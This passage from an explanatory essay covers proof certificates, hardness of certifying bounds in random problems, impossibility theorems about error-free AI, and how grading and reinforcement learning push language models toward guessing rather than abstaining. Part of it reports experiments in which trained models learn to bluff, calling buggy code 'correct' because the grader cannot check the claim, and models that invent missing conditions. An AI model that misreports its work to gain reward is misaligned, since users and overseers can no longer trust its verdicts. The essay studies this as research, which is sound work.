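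These sizes should be interpreted with caution. Both proofs are far shorter than a list of the candidates, since there are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours. Part of the size also depends on the format. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. Nobody knows how long the shortest proof is. An idea like Cook's might replace the terabytes with a few pages, but there may be no such idea.

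For six colours, progress so far has come from finding witnesses. *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) prints a colouring of the numbers from 1 to 537, which a computer can confirm in a fraction of a second by checking about 72,000 sums. But *Schur Number Five* suggests that proving where the colourings stop "might be beyond any computational method".

### Finding and certifying in random problems

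Pigeonhole formulas and colouring problems have a lot of structure, which might make them unusual. In some random problems, too, a solver can quickly find an excellent answer but apparently cannot certify that no other answer is much better.

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which physicists introduced in 1975 to study disordered magnets, is one of these. It can be pictured as an organizer dividing n people into two groups. Each pair has a random score, positive if the two would like to be together and negative if they would rather be apart. The organizer adds the scores of pairs in the same group, subtracts those of separated pairs, and wants the largest possible total. On the usual scale, the best division of a large random group has a value of about 1.53.

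*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to this optimum. It starts with everyone undecided and repeatedly shifts each person slightly towards one group or the other, based on the scores and the current leanings of the rest. At the end it rounds each leaning to a definite choice. For any fixed accuracy, the running time grows only as n², and the probability of success tends to one as n grows.

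Montanari had to assume a technical property of the model. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*. They cite two 2026 papers, one by H.-B. Chen and one by OpenAI, that claim to prove a property of this kind, but they do not rely on those proofs. They developed their algorithm with the help of an AI model. Once n is large enough, halving the permitted error only doubles the bound on the algorithm's work.

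A certificate has to show that no division of this particular group exceeds some value. The standard method is to relax the problem by letting people belong to the groups in any positive or negative amounts, with only the total of the squares fixed. The optimum of this easier problem is the largest eigenvalue of the table of scores, which a computer can find quickly. No actual division can exceed it, but for a large random group this eigenvalue is about 2. An organizer might therefore have a division worth 1.52 and be able to prove only that none is worth more than about 2.

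Afonso Bandeira, Dmitriy Kunisky and Alexander Wein argue in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (2019) that no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better. Suppose an algorithm could certify a bound of 1.99 for nearly all random groups. It could not certify that bound for a random-looking table of scores in which someone had hidden a division worth more than 1.99, because the bound would be false. The algorithm would therefore distinguish tables with a hidden division from ordinary ones, and it could be used to build a fast method for a related problem, detecting a faint pattern in noise. Bandeira and colleagues conjecture that no such method exists.

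The conjecture rests on the failure of a broad family of tests, those that compute a low-degree polynomial from the data. This is serious evidence but not a proof, and Dias and Lima mention counterexamples that other researchers built to probe the limits of such reasoning.

On the evidence view, an organizer who knows that the scores are random can be almost sure that no division is worth much more than 1.53, because random groups almost never have one that is. But this confidence depends on knowing where the table came from. If somebody had hidden a better division in it, and the conjecture is right, the organizer would have no fast way of noticing and would be just as confident. A certificate would protect against this mistake.

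Random 3-SAT shows the same pattern. Each formula consists of randomly chosen clauses with three alternatives each. With three clauses per variable, simple algorithms find a satisfying assignment for nearly every large formula. Above roughly 4.27 clauses per variable, nearly every large formula is unsatisfiable. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. The probability that a satisfying assignment exists cannot be larger than that, so one can be practically certain that the formula is unsatisfiable before reading it. Proving this for a particular formula is much harder. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio of clauses to variables above the threshold, nearly all such formulas require resolution proofs of exponential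 length.

In 2002 Uriel Feige proposed that the difficulty is not limited to resolution. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, state his hypothesis in terms of the largest share of clauses that any assignment satisfies. For a random formula with many clauses per variable, this share is close to 7/8. Under his hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify for most random formulas that the share is below even 99%, or any other fixed percentage under 100, however large the fixed number of clauses per variable.

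The known polynomial-time methods need about √n clauses per variable to prove that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable. For a million variables that is on the order of 1,000, although about 4.27 are enough to make the formula unsatisfiable. The methods need so many partly because they look for contradictions in the statistics of small groups of variables. Suppose either exactly one or all three of a clause's alternatives are true, with the four possible cases equally likely. The clause is always satisfied, yet any two alternatives look like independent coin tosses, so a method that compares only pairs would find no contradiction.

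Sometimes a certificate exists but nobody knows how to find it quickly. Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed in 2006 that random formulas with n variables and about n^1.4 clauses nearly always have short certificates of unsatisfiability, while the known algorithms need about n^1.5 clauses. With only a fixed number of clauses per variable, there may be no short certificates. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that for some random formulas with longer clauses, even a refuter that can guess a certificate would fail.

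If P = NP, a solver could compute the optimum in each case, and both Feige's hypothesis and the conjecture of Bandeira and colleagues would be false. Proving either one would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. A single good algorithm could refute either one, but the new algorithm for 3-SAT does not, because its running time is far from polynomial. In October 2026, Chan and Xu refuted a close relative of Feige's hypothesis for the quantum version of 3-SAT, in which each random clause forbids one direction in an eight-dimensional space instead of one of eight assignments. They found that two clauses sharing one variable often conflict in a way that ordinary clauses cannot, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can use these conflicts to certify that no quantum state comes close to satisfying all the clauses.

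## Why an error-free AI must be able to give up

The limits in the last two sections apply to every program, including language models, but they concern formal proofs and formulas rather than the questions people ask a chatbot. Bastounis and colleagues tried to close this gap with the consistent reasoning paradox, a five-part theorem about simple arithmetic problems that people can word in many ways.

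A solver reasons consistently if it always gives an answer and, whenever it gets one wording of a problem right, also gets every equivalent wording right. People usually reason this way. If they are told that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm tall, they say that Lisa is taller, no matter who is mentioned first.

### Two treatments and a tie

In the paper's main example, a patient called Jen can receive two chemotherapy treatments. The first delivers 1/10 of a unit per second and the second delivers 1/2. She needs one unit in total, in the shortest possible time. Whenever the rates differ, the best plan is to use only the faster treatment, which here means two seconds of the second. If both rates are 1/2, every split that adds up to two seconds is right, such as one second of each.

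The difficulty comes from how a question describes the rates. Following Turing, Bastounis and colleagues represent a number by a program that, given any n, prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of that number. The number 1, for example, can be represented by a program that always prints 1, or by one that prints 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, with as many 9s as the requested accuracy requires. Every number has infinitely many such programs, so every dosage problem has infinitely many equivalent wordings.

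A small collection of problems is enough for the argument. Suppose the faster treatment always delivers 1/2 per second, and the slower one falls short of this by 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 or a later number in the series. Either treatment can be the slower one, and the collection also includes the tie. Two seconds of the faster treatment is always a correct answer, and durations that are off by 0.1 still count as correct in the theorem.

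### One wording per problem, or all of them

According to the first part of the paradox, if someone picks one wording for each problem, some program answers all the chosen wordings correctly and never gives a wrong answer to any other wording. The program can compute both rates more and more precisely until one is clearly larger, then recommend that treatment. This method would run forever on the tie. But the selection contains only one wording of the tie, so the program can store that wording with an answer, such as two seconds of the first treatment. It never answers other wordings of the tie, so it never gets them wrong.

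The second part is that a program that answers every wording will be wrong on infinitely many of them. The tie has infinitely many wordings, and no program can recognize them all. It might seem that a solver doesn't need to recognize them, since any split is right in a tie and the solver only has to avoid the slower treatment when one is slower.

Even this is impossible, because one can construct a question from the solver's own code. As in Turing's argument about machines that get stuck, the question contains a program that runs a copy of the solver on that same question. When asked for a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, the program runs the copy for n steps and prints 1/2 if the copy has not answered yet. Suppose the copy answers after 1,000 steps and recommends the first treatment. The program for the first rate then prints 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for every n from 1,000 upwards. For smaller n it prints 1/2, which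 is within 2⁻ⁿ of that value, so all its answers describe the same slightly lower rate. The first treatment is therefore the slower one, which makes the solver's recommendation wrong.

If the copy recommends the second treatment, the second rate is lower. If it recommends one second of each treatment, either rate can be lower, because an even split is right only when the rates are equal.

If the programs are written in MATLAB, the failing question is about as long as the solver's code plus at most 3,300 characters. Another 12 characters are enough to produce a trillion different failing questions.

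Bastounis and colleagues stress that these problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. They are also easier than determining whether two wordings describe the same problem. If a question gives the number of polar bears in the Sahara as zero times some number, one can answer it without knowing that number.

The error in this example would hardly affect Jen, because two seconds of the slightly slower treatment would leave her short by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. Under the theorem, the answer is still wrong because the recommended durations and the correct ones are two seconds apart. The mistake would matter more if the question were simply which treatment is faster.

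### Checking an answer when several are right

A solver that always answers must sometimes be wrong. According to the third part of the paradox, a second program built to catch its errors will itself be wrong infinitely often if it always gives a verdict. Bastounis and colleagues call detecting the errors "strictly harder" than solving the problems, because it remains impossible even if the checker receives a correct solution to each problem, whereas a solver with the same help could just copy the solution.

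Giving the checker a correct solution is not enough, because a question may have several right answers. Suppose the solver recommends two seconds of the first treatment, and the correct solution given to the checker is two seconds of the second. If the first treatment is slower, the solver was wrong, but if the two are equally fast, both answers are right. The checker therefore has to distinguish a tie from a very small difference. It can confirm a difference by computing enough digits, but no number of matching digits confirms a tie.

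In this case, the answer "two seconds of the first treatment" is correct only if no other plan is faster, and the answer itself contains no proof of that.

We could also let a checker toss coins and accept, say, a 95% chance of a correct verdict. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this doesn't help. If a randomized checker has a better than even chance of being right on each question in some set, then a checker without randomness can be right on all of them. It simulates the randomized checker on every possible sequence of one toss, then two tosses, and so on. For each verdict, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to it, and it stops when one total exceeds one half. Only the correct verdict's total can exceed one half, and it eventually does. Since no checker without randomness is right on the whole collection, no randomized checker has a better than even chance of being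 right on each question in it.

In this sense, confidence above one half is no easier to reach than certainty. But the result concerns what is possible, not how long it takes. Simulating every sequence of 100 tosses would take about 10³⁰ runs.

The theorem concerns only the worst question, so a checker can still be calibrated on the questions it usually receives. The theorem also doesn't imply that an AI must be either certain or clueless, though Hansen (2026), one of the paper's five authors, comes close to saying so in a talk announcement, predicting that an AI will be either right with 100% confidence or not "more than 50% sure".

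### A right answer that nobody can prove

In the fourth part, an AI gives a correct answer that neither it nor any other AI can explain. Bastounis and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a proof from the standard axioms of set theory.

For example, the first rate could depend on a search for a contradiction in those axioms. The program prints 1/2 until the search finds a contradiction, and a slightly lower rate after that. The second rate is always 1/2. If the axioms are consistent, the two rates are equal, and a stored answer of two seconds of the first treatment is right. But a proof that this answer is right would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. As with the 748-state Turing machine described earlier, someone who accepts stronger axioms could still prove that the answer is right.

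### The "I don't know" function and the time limit

The fifth part shows that a solver can accept every wording, never be wrong and prove each answer it gives. This solver also takes a time limit, M. It computes both rates with increasing precision until they differ by more than the possible error, then recommends the faster treatment. If the time runs out first, it replies "I don't know". When the rates differ by a millionth, 22 binary digits are enough. With a large enough M, the solver can answer any question except the tie.

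Bastounis and colleagues call an AI trustworthy if it is never wrong but may say "I don't know". Its "I don't know" function is 1 for every question the AI answers when given enough time, and 0 for every question to which it always replies "I don't know". For the dosage solver, the function is 0 for every wording of the tie and 1 for every other question.

This function belongs to a class called Σ₁ (read "sigma one"). A function with values 0 and 1 is in Σ₁ if some program can compute it by starting with 0 for each question and changing the answer to 1 at most once, so only a 1 is sure to be final. Equivalently, the questions with value 1 are semi-decidable.

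Every trustworthy AI has an "I don't know" function in Σ₁. Conversely, every function in Σ₁ is the "I don't know" function of some trustworthy AI with a time limit, provided that a single program can solve all the questions where the function has value 1.

A solver without M would have to determine for itself when to stop. The construction from the solver's own code also shows that no such solver can always stop, answer every question except the tie correctly, and return "I don't know" for the tie. The two rate programs print 1/2 until their copy of the solver stops. If the copy returns "I don't know", one rate turns out to be lower, so the solver should have recommended a treatment. If the copy recommends a treatment, that treatment turns out to be the slower one.

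A programmer could limit the solver to, say, 50 binary digits. The solver would then always stop and never give a wrong answer, but it would output "I don't know" for some questions it could have answered with 60 digits. Any other fixed limit has the same problem. The solver can confirm one by one which questions it can answer, but no program can identify the rest in advance. When the solver reaches its limit, the rates may be equal or just very close. If they are equal, any recommendation to use one treatment for two seconds would have been right, but the solver cannot determine this.

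### Choosing the truth to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a similar-sounding conclusion with a shorter argument. They consider a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and some program can compute it. They define a model as hallucinating in this world if it is still wrong about at least one question no matter how many correct examples it is trained on.

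The proof uses the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models that a program can generate, including each model at every stage of its training. It then chooses the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second question differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. The fifth model, for example, is therefore wrong about the fifth question and every later one. A program can compute the correct answers by running the models, so the world meets the requirements.

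This proof starts with a fixed set of models and then constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts them. It shows that no model can learn every possible set of correct answers, but it doesn't show that a model must fail on the answers that are true in our world. Xu and colleagues also prove that if a program can list a collection of possible worlds, some model can learn to answer without error in any one of them after finitely many examples.

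Bastounis and colleagues consider the general claim that hallucination is inevitable a trivial consequence of the halting problem, because a chatbot that always answers questions about whether programs stop must sometimes be wrong. Their own paradox is the stronger result because arithmetic determines the right answers and only the wording of the problems depends on the solver.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. Their theorem covers only models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, count "I don't know" as a valid answer that a model can always give.

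Xu and colleagues also tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked the models to list all strings of a given length made from the letters a and b. The list doubles with each added letter, so any model whose running time is polynomial must eventually fail. All five failed by length seven, where the list has only 128 strings. That list is too short for exponential growth to matter, so the theorem doesn't explain these failures.

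### How much the theorems say about real systems

Both results depend on questions of unlimited length, because a table of correct answers could cover any finite number of questions. Bastounis and colleagues argue that an AI with human-level intelligence could not limit the length of the questions it accepts. They point out that a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 00…01 however many zeros came before it, so the AI would have to do the same. But finding the last digit of a long string is much easier than working out what a long program will do, so the example shows only that people can answer some kinds of question, however long.

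The shortest question a solver fails is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the solver's code. A solver that always answers and is right on every question up to some length must therefore have code nearly that long. A language model's code includes its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so a failing question built from all of that code would be far longer than anything the model can read at once.

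Bastounis and colleagues reply that one needs only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic, which may be short. This is convincing for a program with a separate arithmetic routine, but it is less clear what the corresponding part of a language model would be, since the same weights serve many purposes.

Each solver also fails on different questions. A second solver could run the first, wait for its answer and then compute the rates precisely enough to see which treatment is faster. So these questions are not hard in general, and a user is unlikely to ask one by accident.

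Bastounis and colleagues also gave dosage questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot answered one question correctly and another incorrectly, and could not check a proposed alternative even when given a correct answer. These results resemble the first three parts of the paradox but are not evidence for it, because the theorem guarantees errors on questions constructed from a model's own code, and chatbots can fail on other questions for many reasons.

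Both theorems also require a model to make no errors. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply to Xu and colleagues that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. For example, suppose users ask the first question on an infinite list half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards would make about one mistake per million questions asked.

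Enough correct training examples can make the error rate as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question. The proof of this uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the examples and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With enough examples, new questions become rare.

The method is impractical because the proof needs more training examples than there are possible questions up to the length it covers, and there are already about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues use it only to argue that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, including the computation it needs, rather than the limit shown by the diagonal argument. Their theorem allows a question to have several right answers and holds even if no program can compute them, so it also covers the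 dosage problems. But it assumes that the questions in use come from the same source as the training examples, so it gives no protection against someone who has the model's code and picks questions to make it fail.

For uses where any error is unacceptable, Bastounis and colleagues suggest making a chatbot trustworthy in one area at a time. The chatbot could pass dosage questions to the solver with the time limit, and its developers could add similar solvers for other kinds of problem. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it does not apply to models that get information from databases or other tools as well as from training examples. In the version Bastounis and colleagues describe, the prompt must state that a question is a dosage problem, so the guarantee depends on the user classifying it correctly.

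## The view that scoring and training create the asymmetry

The theorems of Bastounis and colleagues do not prevent a language model from saying "I don't know". According to the scoring view, models seldom say it because developers train and select them with scores that favour answering.

### What the first stage of training makes unavoidable

Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would hallucinate even if their training text contained no errors, because they learn to imitate that text. People who write about somebody's birthday usually give a date, so a model that imitates them well will also give one, including for people whose birthdays were not in its training text. The proof relates producing valid answers to recognizing them.

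The same argument covers questions whose answers are too hard to compute. Suppose the training text contains many encrypted messages, each followed by the correct decryption. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can decrypt a new message better than by chance. A base model will still offer a decryption, because it was trained on text in which one always followed, and the decryption will nearly always be wrong.

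A model that never hallucinates is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The argument about base models doesn't apply to this model because it would imitate human text poorly. In a summary for general readers, they add that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain on those.

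After the first stage, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. So what the model learns to do when unsure depends on the scores.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under right-or-wrong grading, some guess is always better than "I don't know", however unsure the solver is. One of finitely many plausible answers is right, so at least one has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so its expected score is about 0.003 points. "This problem has no solution" also scores zero on a test where every problem has a solution.

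Nine of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which counts a software repair only if it passes a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

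The survey covers only the most prominent tests, and some less prominent ones list "I don't know" as a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the prominent tests matter most because developers use them to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from this use of the tests.

Accuracy can favour the less reliable model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

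### A price for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. The solver should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

This penalty makes the target the break-even point. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive exactly when p is greater than t.

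| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 40% likely to be right | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain scoring) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The first version of the paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%. The 2026 version corrects the penalty to 3.

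Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. A model that is told the penalty can guess when it is zero and answer more cautiously when it is high, so a single model can do well at every penalty level. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better under some penalties and a model that guesses more scores better under others.

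Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating a scoring rule by giving the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no stated rule, the method reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the method raised every model's score (GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

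The method also raised accuracy slightly when the models were told to guess freely. But the models then chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so this result has little to do with abstention.

### Training on problems that have no solution

If scoring causes the asymmetry, changing the scores during training should change how models behave. Peng and colleagues tested this for problems without a solution. They trained small models on 637 problems, 289 of them unsolvable, and tested them on 899 others. Most were puzzles whose solvability a program can determine, such as mazes and the game of 24. The rest came from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A language model added contradictions to make AIME problems unsolvable, and the researchers checked the test problems by hand.

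One of the altered problems defines N as the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The solver must find the sum of the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000. N is 5694, so the sum is 5 + 694 = 699. The altered version adds the condition that N and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7. But 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6, so no answer fits, and a solver finds this out only after solving the original problem.

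During training, a model earned 1 point for a right answer or for labeling a problem without a solution "unsolvable". It earned nothing for a wrong answer and lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. It could also say that a problem was beyond its capabilities. It earned points for this if its share of correct attempts was below a target, and lost points if the share was above it. The target rose towards 100% as training went on.

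The half-point penalty is meant to stop models from giving up too early. Suppose a beginner solves 10% of the solvable puzzles and thinks there is a 30% chance that the current one has no solution. Attempting it earns 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 points on average. Without the penalty, answering "unsolvable" earns 0.3 points on average, so the beginner should give up. With the penalty, that answer earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points, so the beginner should try, even though its belief about the puzzle hasn't changed.

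Training improved both detection and solving in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. Most of the gain in solving came from the kinds of puzzles it was trained on. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 96.5% on the easier mazes, but only from 67.9% to 69.6% on the competition problems.

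Peng and colleagues also trained models without any unsolvable problems, and found what they call capability collapse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model detected 68.8% of the unsolvable test problems when there was no penalty for false claims of unsolvability, and 4.2% when the penalty was half a point. Because "unsolvable" was never the right answer in training, using the label could only lose points, and the model nearly stopped using it. The 4-billion-parameter model's detection rate fell less, from 62.6% to 44.4%.

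In a third model, based on Llama, detection fell from 34.6% to 4.1% after training on solvable problems alone, even without the penalty. The two Qwen models had improved under the same conditions, but the drop is still concerning because Peng and colleagues report that most training sets for reasoning consist mainly of solvable problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites a related finding from *Hallucination Tax* (Song and colleagues, 2025) that models trained with reinforcement learning may invent a condition that a question leaves out and then answer with high confidence.

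A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. If asked for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20, it might decline because the question doesn't give the unit of length, when it actually needs the length of a side. *Abstain-R1* therefore also rewards a model for naming the missing information, which makes it harder to earn points by refusing at random.

### When a program can check only one of the answers

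Training can also favour a claim about all candidates over a claim that a single witness can prove, because nobody can check the first. Running a program on an input where it fails confirms that it has a bug, but no number of tests can confirm that it is correct for every input. A grader that relies on tests will therefore reward the answer "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this leads a model to bluff. In their experiments with code, "correct" always earns b points, whether or not it is true. "Buggy" earns r points if it comes with an input that reveals the bug, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr points on average, and a bluff earns b. To a first approximation, training should lead to honest attempts if pr is greater than b and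 to bluffs if it is smaller. One of their models found a valid input 73.5% of the time before training, so r would have to be at least 1.36 times b to favor honest attempts.

They tested this on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. No run that started with pr greater than b collapsed, which they define as being honest on at most 20% of the relevant problems. Many runs that started below that threshold collapsed, but some recovered because the model got better at honest attempts before it stopped making them.

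To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the answer-checking program with a lottery that gave points for honest verdicts at random, as often as the untrained model's attempts had succeeded, so improving brought no benefit. In one set of logic puzzles, with pr at 95% of b, all four models trained with the checker ended up honest on 68% to 85% of the problems, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed. Each pair of runs started with the same model and average reward. This is strong evidence for the scoring view, at least for models of this size.

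However, if the reward for honestly reporting flaws is too large, models report flaws that don't exist. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

In the experiments on school mathematics, "I don't know" earns points without a check. Before this training, the model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly. If "I don't know" earns more than about 70% of the points for a right answer, the model scores higher on average by never attempting a problem. It could score higher still by abstaining only on the problems it would get wrong, but it would have to identify them first.

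### Rewarding a model for stopping early

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with people on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones were school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. The 83 people in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones, although they needed at most about a quarter of their text to identify the missing information.

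Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore subtracted points for everything a model wrote after first mentioning that something was missing. The reward is 0.5, plus 0.5 for a correct reply, minus half the share of sentences that come after that first mention. Suppose a model first mentions the gap in its tenth sentence and correctly abstains. If it stops after 12 sentences, two come after the mention and the reward is about 0.92. If it continues to 40 sentences, 30 come after the mention and the reward falls to about 0.63.

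They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters this way. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. A simpler reward that only penalized length reduced accuracy by 9 points.

A third reward gave points only for correct replies, including correct abstentions. It also improved abstention, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points and hardly shortened the reasoning. Much of the improvement in abstention may therefore come from rewarding it at all, while the penalty for superfluous sentences mainly reduces computation. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the instructions warned the models that information might be missing. Users seldom warn models of this, so the improvement could be smaller in ordinary use.

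### Knowing when to abstain

The main objection to the scoring view is that better scoring removes the reason to bluff but doesn't improve the solver's estimate of how likely it is to be right. A solver that is 95% sure of everything will answer every question under a 75% confidence target, however many points it loses.

The SimpleQA experiment supports this objection. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, so they did respond to the incentive. But with penalties of 3 and 9, Kalai and colleagues found that all four averaged below zero when they answered in the usual way, so each would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. They present this as an advantage of stated penalties, which reveal overconfidence that accuracy hides. They also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

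One reply is that training can improve the estimates too. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model gives an answer and a probability s that it is right. The reward is the average score the model would get if it answered only when s was at least the target, with every target from 0 to 1 equally likely. This equals 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one.

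Under this rule, a model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. If its true chance of being right is q and it states s, its expected reward is 2qs − s², which is highest when s equals q. With a 40% chance of being right, a model has an expected reward of 0.16 points if it states 40% and −0.09 if it states 90%. A model that states q has an expected reward of q², so it still gains by becoming more accurate. The forecaster who says 25% every morning would score lower than one who can tell wet days from dry ones.

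Other researchers train models to follow a stated target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a single fixed penalty produces a model suited to a single target. With a penalty of 1, for example, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, which is too bold for medical advice and may be too timid for brainstorming. Its method trains one model for many targets, and the experiments show competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) similarly trains one model in mathematics with five rewards for abstaining, from 0 to 0.8 of the reward for a right answer.

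It is less clear that estimates learned on one kind of problem carry over to another. Peng and colleagues' model detected 99% of the impossible sets in the game of 24 but only 40.4% of the flawed competition problems, up from 14.8%. They also tested it on two kinds of puzzle it had not been trained on. In logic puzzles about who lives in which house, detection rose from 69% to 87%. In the 8-puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles into order, it rose from 0% to only 15.8%.

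The trained model also never gave the reply that a competition problem was beyond its capabilities, although it failed on about 30% of the solvable ones and missed about 60% of the flaws. Training had rewarded this reply on problems that the model usually got wrong, and the model did use it for more than a quarter of the problems in one type of route puzzle. The incentive alone was not enough to produce the reply in mathematics, perhaps partly because only 82 of the 637 training problems came from the competition.

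This kind of training is also harder to apply to open research problems, because nobody can say whether the label "unsolvable" is right until someone finds a solution or proves that there is none. Peng and colleagues could reward the label because a program had ruled out every solution or somebody had planted a contradiction. A grader could still give points for "I don't know", which needs no proof, but would have no record of right and wrong answers on open problems to use in setting the reward. A model therefore has to learn how confident to be on them from problems whose answers people already know.

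## What a failed search tells the solver

On the evidence view, how much the solver learns from a failed search depends on p, the probability before the search that a solution exists, and S, the probability that the search would miss a solution if there were one.

### How much one failure is worth

Suppose a solver works on 1,000 problems, 500 of which have a solution, and its search finds 60% of the solutions that exist. It solves 300 problems and fails on 700, of which 200 have a solution that it missed and 500 have none. After a failure, the probability that a solution exists is therefore 200/700, or about 29%. In general, the solver misses an existing solution with probability pS, and it faces a problem without a solution with probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the first of these by their sum:

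P(solvable given failure) = pS/(pS + 1 − p)

Suppose a solver tries 1,000 problems, half of which have solutions. If its search solves only 10% of the solvable problems, it misses 450 of them and fails on 950 problems in total. A failed search therefore lowers the probability that a problem has a solution from 50% to only 47%. A failed search provides the least evidence about the hardest problems, because it would probably miss their solutions even if they existed.

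| Share of existing solutions that the search finds | Probability of a solution after failure, if it was 50% before | The same, if it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If S, the probability that the search misses an existing solution, is 0, then a failed search proves that no solution exists. If the search could never have succeeded, S is 1 and its failure leaves the estimated probability of a solution unchanged.

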